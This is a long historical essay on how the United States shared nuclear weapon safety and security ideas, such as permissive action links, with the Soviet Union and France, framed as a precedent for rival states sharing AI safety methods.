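# Sharing nuclear safety and security technology between rival states, and what it suggests for AI safety

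## Why a state might want its rival's weapons to be safe

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each has to keep its weapons from exploding by accident and away from anyone not authorized to fire them. Since the early 1960s the United States has sometimes helped other nuclear states do this and sometimes refused. It has even helped states whose missiles were aimed at American cities. In the 1960s, for example, American officials told the Soviet Union about the coded locks on American weapons. Some researchers now treat this history as a precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). They propose that rival states share methods for making AI systems safe but keep secret what makes their own systems powerful.

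The reason to help a rival make its weapons safe is that its accidents can kill people in other countries. If a warhead explodes by accident at an air base, the government there may have minutes to decide whether an enemy has attacked, and it may fire back if it guesses wrong. If an officer launches a missile without orders, the leaders of the country it hits cannot quickly tell whether the officer's government meant to attack. A lock on American weapons cannot prevent either event in Russia, so American supporters of sharing argued that keeping the lock secret wastes half its value.

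Accidental detonation was a real danger even for the United States, which had more money to spend on weapons engineering than any other country. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and by the usual account the accident tripped all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the bombs.

But a state that explains to a rival how to lock a warhead may also reveal how its own warheads work, or how to open the same lock on a stolen one. It may also make the rival's arsenal more usable. In principle, sharing is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the harm that disaster would do to the sharing state, exceeds the value of the secrets and military advantage it gives up. Nobody can estimate these quantities reliably. In practice, a good deal depends on the particular device and what the recipient has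 to learn to use it.

### Safety devices

Nuclear safety technology is any equipment or procedure that prevents an accidental nuclear explosion or a reactor accident. Nuclear security technology prevents theft, sabotage or unauthorized use. Secrecy matters much more for security, because safety engineers protect against hazards such as fires, crashes and lightning, while security engineers protect against people who could use technical documents to find weak spots. For example, the United States has usually treated the special arming signal that protects its weapons against stray electricity as unclassified, but it still classifies how its weapons' locks work.

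*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, gives the American safety requirements. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In any one accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million. A third requirement, one-point safety, is that if the chemical explosive that compresses the nuclear core goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

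To prevent an accidental detonation, designers seal a weapon's critical parts inside a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Current can get through only via two switches called stronglinks, and both must operate before the weapon can fire. One of them requires a human operator to enter a signal that the weapon does not store. The signal becomes a complex pattern of long and short pulses that lightning or static would almost never produce, and the switch locks up if it receives any other pattern.

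The other stronglink depends on an environmental sensing device (ESD), which the Pentagon now calls a trajectory-sensing subsystem. The ESD blocks arming until the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real launch or drop. A warhead on a ballistic missile accelerates hard, then falls freely, then decelerates as it re-enters the atmosphere, and the ESD has to register these stages in the right order. A warhead that falls off a truck or is stolen without its missile never goes through that sequence, so an ESD provides some security as well as safety.

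Enough heat or force will destroy any barrier, so designers add weaklinks, which are parts that the weapon cannot fire without and that fail early. One example is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. A fire hot enough to destroy a stronglink will already have destroyed the weaklink and disabled the weapon.

Engineers count on a single stronglink to keep out stray energy in all but about one accident in a thousand. If two stronglinks fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is the official limit. This holds only if no single flaw or event can defeat both switches, so American weapons typically use two different stronglinks with different signals.

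These figures are design requirements, which the people who handle the weapons can still undermine. In a paper from the Arms Control Association, Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals, recalled a US Air Force safety review that found a fault in maintenance procedures that could have let a lightning strike trigger a nuclear detonation while crews worked on a weapon. He also described a later Air Force review, which concluded that most nuclear weapons storage sites in Europe fell short of US security requirements.

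Insensitive high explosive is also a safety measure, but it changes the bomb itself. Conventional high explosive can go off in a crash or a fire, and even with no nuclear yield the blast can scatter plutonium. The insensitive kind uses TATB, a compound so hard to set off that American standards treat the chance of accidental initiation as negligible. It is also heavier and bulkier, and the Department of Defense accepts that some warheads cannot use it for that reason. A state that wants it in an existing warhead would probably have to redesign the warhead, so advice about the explosive could quickly become advice about bomb design.

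### The permissive action link

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorizing code. PALs belong with security technology because they are meant to prevent unauthorized use, though the Pentagon classifies them separately as "use control".

The United States worried first about its allies. Around 1960, American inspectors visited a German airfield where an aircraft stood ready for take-off with a German pilot in the cockpit and fully operational American nuclear weapons on board. The only American control over the weapons was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

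President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. The papers of that order, *NSAM 160*, set out four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a single deranged individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. keeping American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in combat;
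4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

The early coded switches covered only the first items on this list. In the prototype that Agnew described in 1961, a small decoder sat in a hard-to-reach place inside the weapon and interrupted the circuits needed for arming. A cable ran from the decoder to a connector that the crew could reach. The decoder completed the circuits only when it received the right signal through that connector. The Category A switch, an electromechanical device for missiles, took a four-digit code from a portable unit that the crew plugged into the weapon.

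A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so someone trying one every five seconds would get through them all in about 14 hours. Designers also recognized that a person with enough skill and time might wire around the switch without the code.

Later locks dealt with both problems. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists Category F as a 12-digit switch that accepts multiple codes and locks out the user after a limited number of tries. If, for illustration, the lock allowed ten tries and only one of the trillion possible codes were valid, a guesser would have one chance in a hundred billion. Different codes let commanders unlock only some groups of weapons, run exercises without unlocking any, or disable a weapon. Designers also buried the lock deep in the weapon and protected it against tampering, so that trying to bypass it disables the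 weapon until a factory rebuilds it.

The right code only makes arming possible. The crew still needs an authenticated order that originates with the president, the operator has to enter the arming signal, and the environmental sensing device (ESD) has to detect the flight.

Opinions differ on how strong these locks are. By the late 1980s some American specialists believed that even a national laboratory that had the weapon and a full set of drawings could not set it off without the code. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense safety manual, makes the weaker claim that coded devices such as PALs "delay" unauthorized people from achieving a detonation.

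A lock also gives no protection if its owner leaves it open. The American armed forces resisted PALs for years, partly because they feared that a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported that Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, but that did not directly address whether the codes had been set to zeros. A rival that accepts a lock could also leave it open, and the state that supplied it might never find out.

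The two-person rule, which needs no lock, requires at least two cleared and certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice the other doing something wrong. One person can therefore hurt the weapon's owner only by colluding with the other.

### What the giver stands to lose

A state could explain the two-person rule to a rival without revealing anything about its weapons. It could also outline how a Category A switch works without revealing much about the bomb. A lock like Category F is harder to share because it has to fit the weapon around it. Engineers who help install one may need to know the recipient's weapon design, and the recipient may learn something about their own country's design. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the recipient would learn, because the United States keeps the details secret.

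Drawings may not be enough either, because some of what weapons engineers know is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and which documents do not capture. An engineer may be able to tell which faults in a switch matter, for instance, without ever having written it down. A state that wants its help to work may therefore have to send people, and a long conversation is harder to check for secrets than a document.

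Opponents of sharing have four standard objections. The help may teach the recipient how the giver's own weapons work or how to defeat them. It rewards proliferation, since a state that builds a bomb against everyone's wishes then gets help looking after it. It may encourage riskier deployment through moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk once protected from some of its consequences. And a government that gives help can lose support at home, where voters and legislators may see only aid to an enemy's nuclear forces.

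The American experience with PALs gives the argument about moral hazard some support. The armed forces accepted the locks largely because they could send locked weapons to more sites in Europe during a crisis while Washington kept control of them. Having more weapons at more sites creates more chances for theft or accident. But dispersed weapons are also harder for an enemy to destroy in a surprise attack, which may reduce the pressure on their owner to fire first. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Scholars also disagree about how well any of the four objections explains why some transfers went ahead and others did not.

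### Two legal limits

American law bars some kinds of help regardless of their merits. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls a class of information called restricted data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. Section 141 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, forbids any exchange of restricted data with other nations except as Section 144 authorizes.

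Section 144, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, lets the president authorize civilian exchanges about reactor development and about health and safety, provided they do not touch the design or fabrication of weapons. The conditions for sharing weapons data are stricter. The receiving nation must have already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, and must need the data to improve its ability to design, develop or make them. The president has to determine that the exchange will promote the common defense without unreasonable risk, and the two governments need a formal agreement. The other nation must also be making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security", a condition that Britain could meet but the Soviet Union could not. Congress added this provision in 1958, and its wording suits an ally that wants to improve its weapons, with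 no separate route for helping a rival make its weapons safer.

In 1994 Congress added an exception that a former enemy could use. It allows exchanges that support treaty verification, international standards for classifying data, and the control of and accounting for nuclear material and weapons. The recipient does not have to contribute to a common defense, but the president must determine that the cooperation will promote the security of both countries and will not put that security at unreasonable risk. The U.S. Code does not specify whether "control of" atomic weapons includes the design of a lock.

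The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data give individual scientists a strong reason to wait for permission. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses such data intending to give an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life, and a safer arsenal is arguably an advantage.

The other limit is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. In Article I, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, to any recipient. It also promises not "in any way" to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire them.

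Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Article I's ban on assistance does not apply to help for these five, which leaves room for safety advice to Russia or China. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty defines them as non-nuclear-weapon states. A lock does not help anyone build a bomb in the ordinary sense, but it might let a government keep finished bombs ready for use when it would otherwise have stored them in pieces. American officials and outside experts later disagreed over whether supplying such technology to Pakistan would break the treaty.

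## Telling the Soviet Union about weapon locks

The American government developed locks called permissive action links (PALs) mainly because control over weapons at allied bases in Europe, like the German airfield with its lone sentry, was weak. President Kennedy wondered whether American control of those weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for fitting locks were under way.

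Not everyone around Kennedy thought the problem was urgent. A task force under General Earle Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under US control adequate, though it recommended steps to stop anyone seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* recounts that Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy the task force had not concentrated on weapons security and that the Defense Department should look into it further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Officials first called the locks "prescribed action links", then changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping the armed forces would mind them less.

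Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, worked out what the locks would cost and how soon engineers could install them. Kennedy attached Wiesner's memorandum to his order of June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The main device was the electromechanical coded switch. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The program had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that was too small. Wiesner answered the worry about readiness by pointing out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, he argued, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock.

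Wiesner set out five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on quick alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at $23.4 million, which covered all the weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those of American units. The locks would therefore restrain American officers as well as foreign ones. This made the locks relevant to the Soviet Union, which kept its warheads away from its allies and had only its own officers to worry about.

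In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the European program the highest national priority. The government moved less urgently on locks for the long-range missiles on its own soil. That August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on those locks until officials had considered a feasibility report.

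### How the Soviets heard about it

The *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular American weekly, published an article about the basic idea in 1961, before Kennedy signed his order. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech on arms restraint in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Supporters of disclosure wanted the Soviet government to learn about the locks and consider fitting its own. The subject came up again in 1963 at a meeting in Chicago and at a Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control as private individuals.

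All this was informal. The two governments signed nothing, and no American engineer inspected a Soviet warhead. Soviet officials did not have to ask for help or admit that their weapons lacked locks. The informality also helped with secrecy. Kennedy's order was secret and marked as restricted data, so nobody could have handed it to a Soviet diplomat, but a speaker could explain what a PAL was for without describing the inside of any weapon.

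That explanation was most of what another nuclear power needed to build the early locks. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the Kennedy administration on the danger of accidental war, said the idea was within the reach of a 12-year-old. A country that could build hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles already had the skills to make a simple coded switch.

Soviet engineers may have lacked evidence that locks were worth adding. Any military might fear, as the American one did, that a lock would fail in a crisis. Wiesner had discussed this with the American services and reported general agreement that the new equipment would not make the weapons less reliable. When Soviet planners learned that the United States was going ahead, they knew that a rival with the same worry had accepted the risk. Any Soviet official who already wanted locks could also cite the American decision to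 colleagues who did not.

Wiesner admitted that the available locks could not make a captured weapon useless, and he recommended research into mechanisms that would destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. McNaughton could describe the principle of a lock without discussing these sensitive matters.

### The objection about alerts

Some American officials objected that locks might make Soviet missiles more dangerous in a crisis. A government that does not fully trust its control over its weapons has a reason to keep them unready. With a reliable lock, it may put its missiles on full alert, and the United States would then face missiles that could be launched within minutes. This is the moral hazard argument applied to a rival, and the American services' own dispersal of locked weapons supported it.

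Soviet practice at the time gave the objection some force. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union controlled its weapons mostly by keeping the warheads away from the missiles. A separate directorate of the defense ministry held the warheads in storage. After an order to use them, its staff would have had to take them out, move them and attach them. Early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board. Naval weapons were an exception, since crews took custody of them once they were on a ship. An arsenal that takes this long to prepare is in some ways reassuring to the other side.

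In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, two months before McNaughton's speech, poor control of nuclear weapons did not keep Soviet leaders from taking a very large risk. They had shipped weapons without locks to an island thousands of miles away, where the people on the spot had their own views about when to use them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, American strategic forces went to DEFCON 2, one step short of general war, while Soviet forces raised their alert level less. Someone who opposed disclosure could take this as proof that an unlocked arsenal makes its owner cautious. But if Soviet leaders were going to take risks like the Cuban deployment anyway, Americans were better off if the weapons had locks.

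Details that came out decades later make this reply look stronger. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) draws on Eastern European archives and interviews with Soviet officers. In September 1962 the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovskii, had a written order drafted that would have let General Issa Pliev, the commander in Cuba, use tactical nuclear missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Malinovskii decided not to sign it, and during the crisis he twice sent cables forbidding any use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's authorization. On 26 October Fidel Castro urged a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded. The same day Pliev, apparently citing Castro's wishes, asked for permission to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused both requests.

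Pliev obeyed, and the colonel in charge of the warheads later insisted that none had left storage. Pliev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command to disobey, but Kramer points out that no technical barrier would have stopped them if they had agreed to act.

The Americans had a similar problem in Turkey. The Jupiter missiles there had no PALs yet, and on Kennedy's orders the Joint Chiefs told the American commander to destroy them rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

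Later events in the Soviet Union partly support the objection. In the second half of the 1960s, the country began deploying missiles in silos with their warheads attached and giving missile crews custody of the armed weapons. Kramer dates the first electronic locks on Soviet strategic missiles to the same years, so Soviet forces became more ready at about the time they got locks. Podvig, however, attributes the change in readiness to the new missiles, which could stay on alert in a way that the old ones could not. If so, the Soviet Union would probably have kept armed missiles in silos with or without locks.

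### Did the Soviet Union copy the idea?

There is fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union adopted locks. Kramer dates them to the latter half of the 1960s for strategic missiles and the early to mid-1970s for tactical weapons. Podvig says only that blocking devices similar to PALs came "much later" than the procedures of the late 1950s, but he describes a command system whose designers required the chance of an unauthorized launch to be about as low as that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime the system could not physically carry out a launch order until the national leadership had sent a preliminary command.

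Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for 30 years, and Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who had become an expert on nuclear command, testified together to the US Senate in September 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), they agreed that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership. Pavlov was advising the government in Moscow and had an obvious motive to reassure the senators. Blair had less reason to flatter Soviet engineers, but he called their safeguards much more stringent than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. American submarine missiles had no such locks at the time.

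The case that American disclosure caused any of this is much weaker. The locks did appear a few years after McNaughton's speech, but several other events in those years would have pushed Soviet leaders the same way. Kramer credits the Cuban crisis, which he thinks taught them that orders and procedures were not enough, especially for weapons abroad. He calls his conclusions tentative because the most important documents were still in closed archives in Moscow.

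The order in which the two countries installed their locks is perhaps the best clue. The United States began with weapons in Europe, where allied troops might seize them, and by one account did not finish fitting use controls to its bombers and strategic missiles until 1976 or 1977. The Soviet Union kept its allies out of the warhead stores in Eastern Europe, which only Soviet troops ran and which even Soviet officers could not enter unless they had duties there. It put its first locks on strategic missiles instead. If these dates are right, the Soviet Union locked its long-range missiles years before the United States, which had told it about locks, finished locking its own.

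This doesn't look like a country working from an American plan. It also fits slightly poorly with Kramer's explanation, because if Cuba had been the main lesson, the tactical weapons stationed abroad would probably have got locks first. The move to silos explains the order better. Once missile crews had charge of armed weapons all year round, the Soviets could no longer rely on keeping warheads away from missiles and needed another safeguard.

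The Soviet Union could have taken the general idea from the Americans and applied it to this problem of its own, or it could have thought of the idea independently. If a 12-year-old could have had the idea, as Schelling remarked, Soviet weapons designers could have had it too. Because the idea was so simple, the United States gave up almost nothing by sharing it, but it is also nearly impossible to show that the disclosure mattered. A reasonable guess is that it helped a little, by strengthening the position of people in Moscow who already had good reasons to want locks. Even a small effect would have justified giving up so little.

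Information also flowed only one way. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its own command system to the United States, including the safeguards that might have calmed American fears of a surprise attack. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), a study of when states share nuclear safety and security technology, starts from the fact that the two superpowers cooperated in this field even during the Cold War, but "cooperated" overstates what happened with the locks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) nonetheless cites the episode as a reason to want a competitor's AI to be safe.

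### Proposals to share more

In 1987 the political scientist Dan Caldwell argued that the United States should share PAL technology. McNaughton had told the Soviets that such locks existed, but by the time of Caldwell's proposal they had their own. The United States could still offer the engineering of its later locks, especially their protection against tampering. That would have been most useful for Soviet tactical weapons, which were numerous, easy to move and less well locked than the missiles.

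American officials also had the most reason to protect this part, because it could show a Soviet engineer how to get past an American weapon's defenses. The Atomic Energy Act was another obstacle, because it had no exception that a former enemy could use until Congress added one in 1994. Caldwell's proposal did not become policy.

Gerald Johnson, a physicist who had handled atomic weapons matters at the Pentagon when the first PALs came in, proposed regular exchanges between the two countries on the safety, security and control of their weapons. Unlike a single transfer of technology, yearly meetings would have let specialists start with harmless subjects and gradually find out what the other side was willing to discuss. The Americans, who knew very little about Soviet safeguards, would also have learned something. But discussing procedures would have done less to secure a badly locked artillery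 shell than providing a better lock, and each side would have worried that the other was using the meetings to look for weaknesses.

No standing exchange of this kind existed by August 1991, when a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes how they held him incommunicado throughout the attempt. Reports that they had taken his instructions for ordering a nuclear launch alarmed Washington. Pavlov assured the senators that the plotters could not have fired intercontinental missiles at the United States even if they had wanted to. Part of the reason, according to Blair, was that the heads of the navy, the air force and the strategic rocket forces had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on these three commanders.

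The coup exposed a problem that better locks would not solve, because a PAL works for anyone who has the code, whether or not they are the lawful government. The plotters included the defense minister, one of the three leaders whose approval a Soviet launch required.

Pavlov was more worried about the 15,000 tactical weapons, which had fewer locks and might be seized by terrorists or others. Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the hearing, proposed a special US-Soviet commission to make both arsenals safer and smaller. He also endorsed Russian proposals to eliminate tactical weapons.

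Three days later, on 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in American tactical weapons and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. He also offered talks on how to store, transport and dismantle warheads safely, how to improve their physical security, and how to change command arrangements to protect better against unauthorized or accidental use. The last of these came close to what McNaughton had sought in 1962, but this time a president was making the offer openly to another head of state. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with cuts of his own. He agreed to discuss warhead safety and said he would put all Soviet strategic forces under a single command to make control of them more reliable.

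The cuts did more to address the poorly locked weapons than the talks did. Both governments pulled thousands of tactical warheads back from the field and promised to destroy many of them, and dismantled warheads don't need locks. American and Soviet officials began talks that autumn, but the Soviet Union broke up in December. The urgent task then was to move warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan into secure storage in Russia, and American money went mostly to moving, guarding and dismantling them. The two governments never announced an agreement to share lock designs. In 1994, their weapons laboratories got a formal framework for joint work on warhead safety and security.

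## Secret American help to the French nuclear program

The French asked the United States for help with missiles, computers and hydrogen bombs, whereas Soviet officials got a description of American locks without asking for it. American officials had to find ways to give the French some of that help without breaking their own laws.

France exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson feared that each new nuclear power made it more likely that the United States would be drawn into a nuclear war, and a presidential order of 1964 prohibited any help to the French weapons program. Richard Nixon changed this policy in 1970. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, explains in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Nixon could not stop the French program and decided he might as well be involved in it. A stronger French force would add to the threat facing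 the Soviet Union, and helping would let Americans learn more about it.

Both governments kept the arrangement quiet because American officials were promoting nonproliferation and French leaders were proud of their independence. It became widely known in 1989, when the Princeton professor Richard Ullman published "The Covert French Connection" in the journal *Foreign Policy*. In 2011 William Burr of the National Security Archive published more than fifty declassified documents through the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The documents reveal a lot about what American officials planned but less about what they told the French.

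### Two programs, one for safety and one for missiles

The French asked for missile help before the safety talks began. A document in the Wilson Center's *French Nuclear History* collection shows that they had approached the Pentagon directly about their ballistic missiles by January 1970. In March 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out three possible kinds of aid in *Military Cooperation with France* (1971): advanced computers, missile assistance and nuclear safety. Nixon approved limited missile help on condition that it did not give France a "distinct new capability", and a companion order covered safety.

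John Morse, a Pentagon official, helped start the safety talks. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research and a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, set their terms in a letter to Jean Blancard, a senior French armaments official. Rogers's *Military Relations with France* (1971), a cable from the secretary of state, carried the text. Foster listed the procedures and systems the two sides could discuss and excluded restricted data. Members of Congress were told about the talks in advance. They asked who had proposed the talks and how they would affect relations with the Soviet Union, and according to Eliot's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Hearings on Projected Nuclear Safety Talks* (1971), all but Senator Stuart Symington approved.

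In November 1971, Foster and Blancard agreed to limit discussions of missiles to existing systems. The early help mostly concerned reliability. By Foster's account, American engineers advised the French on bonding propellant to a missile's casing, drifting gyroscopes and corroding nitrogen tanks. They also addressed French worries that a missile might launch by accident inside a submarine, so some of the safety work took place in the missile program.

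The limit to existing systems did not last. In March 1973 Kissinger let the Pentagon add information on Soviet missile defenses and on hardening missiles against nuclear explosions. That May, according to papers filed with Sonnenfeldt's *Nuclear Cooperation with France* (1973), Foster complained to Blancard that the French were asking an open-ended series of technical questions and that he did not know where an improvement ended and a new weapon began. As an American example, he said that the Polaris A2 was plainly an improved A1, the A3 was a borderline case because it carried several warheads, and Poseidon was a new weapon. Blancard proposed that everything before a missile planned for 1984 or 1985 should count as an existing system, including upgrades that France had not yet built. Foster thought this was an excellent solution. Two years later Ford's memorandum to Secretary of Defense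 Schlesinger extended the help to that new generation.

### What each side wanted

Unlike the British, who bought American missiles, the French wanted to build everything themselves, but without paying for every failed attempt. Robert Galley, their defense minister, hoped that American advice would help France get weapons in 1978 or 1979 that it would otherwise not have had until 1984.

Nixon told President Georges Pompidou in June 1973 that the help came with no political conditions, but Kissinger wanted something in return. He was struggling that summer to keep the Western European governments from uniting against American policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a planning session in August records him calling the French program "a totally cynical exercise". He wanted to make the French want more while giving them only "tidbits". But he also said that if the French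 were going to have a deterrent it ought to be a good one, and he worried that a failed program would bring a neutralist government to power in Paris. In a transcript from the Ford Library, he told Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger that the real quid pro quo was "the basic orientation of French policy".

Safety does not seem to have been either side's main concern. In March 1974 a Pentagon general noted that French political leaders did not find the program on safety and warhead handling particularly valuable. American officials were also willing to use it as leverage. That month, annoyed by the French position at an energy conference in Washington, they planned to slow the safety talks along with the missile help. This suggests that safety was partly a respectable reason for the two governments to keep talking.

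### How negative guidance worked

Negative guidance means telling another party whether its own design ideas are on the right track, without supplying a design. The best-documented case concerns the trigger of the French hydrogen bomb. The trigger, also called the primary, is a small fission bomb that sets off the fusion fuel. A lighter trigger makes the warhead lighter, so a missile can fly farther or carry more warheads. The French had several trigger designs and did not know which to develop.

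Galley met Kissinger and Foster in San Clemente, California, on 31 August 1973. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger proposed running the exchange like a seminar, in which the French would describe three possibilities and the Americans could reply, "That's wrong; that's complicated". Galley said that France had tested two different triggers and that both had worked. Foster replied, "That's no good!", presumably joking that the French now had to choose between them.

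Under the plan, French officials would show Foster their designs and test results. Foster, who was to handle the matter personally, would compare these with what he knew from American weapons and say which approach looked best. He would give no drawings or measurements of American warheads, and Galley repeatedly said he did not want any. The French would then hide where the answer had come from. Galley planned to present it to his own scientists as a conclusion from that year's tests. Blancard pointed out that if an engineer offered three ways of doing something, the official in charge could simply tell him which one to use. Only two or three French people would deal directly with the Americans on warheads.

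Identifying one option out of three takes less than two bits of information (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Anyone could pass that on in a few words, so restricting documents does little to limit this kind of help. Its value depends on how much time and money the recipient would need to find the answer alone. Suppose that only one of the three triggers is worth developing and that each wrong choice takes up two years. A team that tries them in random order will pursue one wrong design on average before it reaches the right one, so the answer saves it about two years and some expensive tests.

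Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1973) that negative guidance on warheads was apparently France's most urgent need and would save it "the most time and money". At a meeting with Schlesinger on 24 September, Galley put help in choosing among three primaries at the top of his list, above missiles and Soviet defenses. He said France would show the Americans all its atomic data to get this help, and that there would be "no written trace" of it.

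It is unclear whether Foster answered the question. He had agreed to answer it in mid-October 1973, but the Americans postponed the meeting and Schlesinger would not go further without word from Kissinger. Then war broke out in the Middle East, and relations with France got worse. In June 1975 Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* advised President Gerald Ford not to pursue warhead design for the time being. That November, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting with M. Conze of France* (1975), an American official told the French that nobody had authorized help with the trigger. Foster could still have said something informally, and the lack of a record doesn't prove much because both sides wanted to leave no written trace.

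A later episode over missile parts shows how hard such answers are to contain. The French had sent the Pentagon samples of material for reentry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. In October 1975 the Americans had a chance to expose the samples to an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, recommended doing so without telling the French, because the legal position was uncertain. But they warned that the French needed only "a simple confirmation" that the material was acceptable, and that an overenthusiastic Pentagon employee might well give it. In May 1976 Ford said he would go ahead and tell the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, about a "nuclear materials test", apparently this one.

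### Was it legal?

The Atomic Energy Act required a formal agreement and a substantial contribution to mutual defense before weapon data could be shared. These conditions were a problem for France, which had no such agreement and had left NATO's military command in 1966. Schlesinger read the passage on mutual defense aloud to Galley, then told him that the Americans could "probably" give negative guidance without running into the legal issue, though it was a delicate matter.

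The argument for this view is that all the design information in the conversation would come from the French. Foster would only react to it, without providing a design himself, and he might base his reactions on general physics that anyone could look up.

The most important part of this reasoning is weak, because the law covers all data concerning weapon design, not only drawings. The French wanted Foster's opinion because it drew on secret American experience that they lacked. An answer based only on public information would have been legal but nearly useless to them. But if Foster told them which trigger to build because the Americans had tested something similar, he conveyed design data, however few words he used.

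The officials did not act as if they fully believed the argument either. Kissinger told Galley in San Clemente that it would be better to stay within limits that did not require going to Congress, because "this is a bad year". Scowcroft reported that the Defense Department was uneasy about giving negative guidance without a formal presidential decision. By 1975 Kissinger himself was advising that help with weapon design would need congressional approval, and he does not seem to have made an exception for a few yes-or-no answers.

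Much of the missile help had a firmer legal basis. In 1961 the two governments had agreed to exchange classified information on subjects such as protection against nuclear effects and the operation of delivery systems. The agreement was suspended in 1966, and Nixon's government revived it. Advice on hardening a missile fits its terms fairly well, but the agreement did not mention warhead design.

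### Where safety turned into capability

The clearest case of safety talks expanding beyond safety came in June 1975, when Kissinger extended the existing safety program to underground nuclear testing in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*. He had a good safety reason. France had tested in the atmosphere as recently as 1974, and he wanted to encourage it to keep all later tests underground, which keeps fallout away from people. But the Americans could also share instruments and other technology that would make the French tests more effective, and better measurements help designers build better bombs. Kissinger still barred sharing restricted data and refused to test French devices in Nevada.

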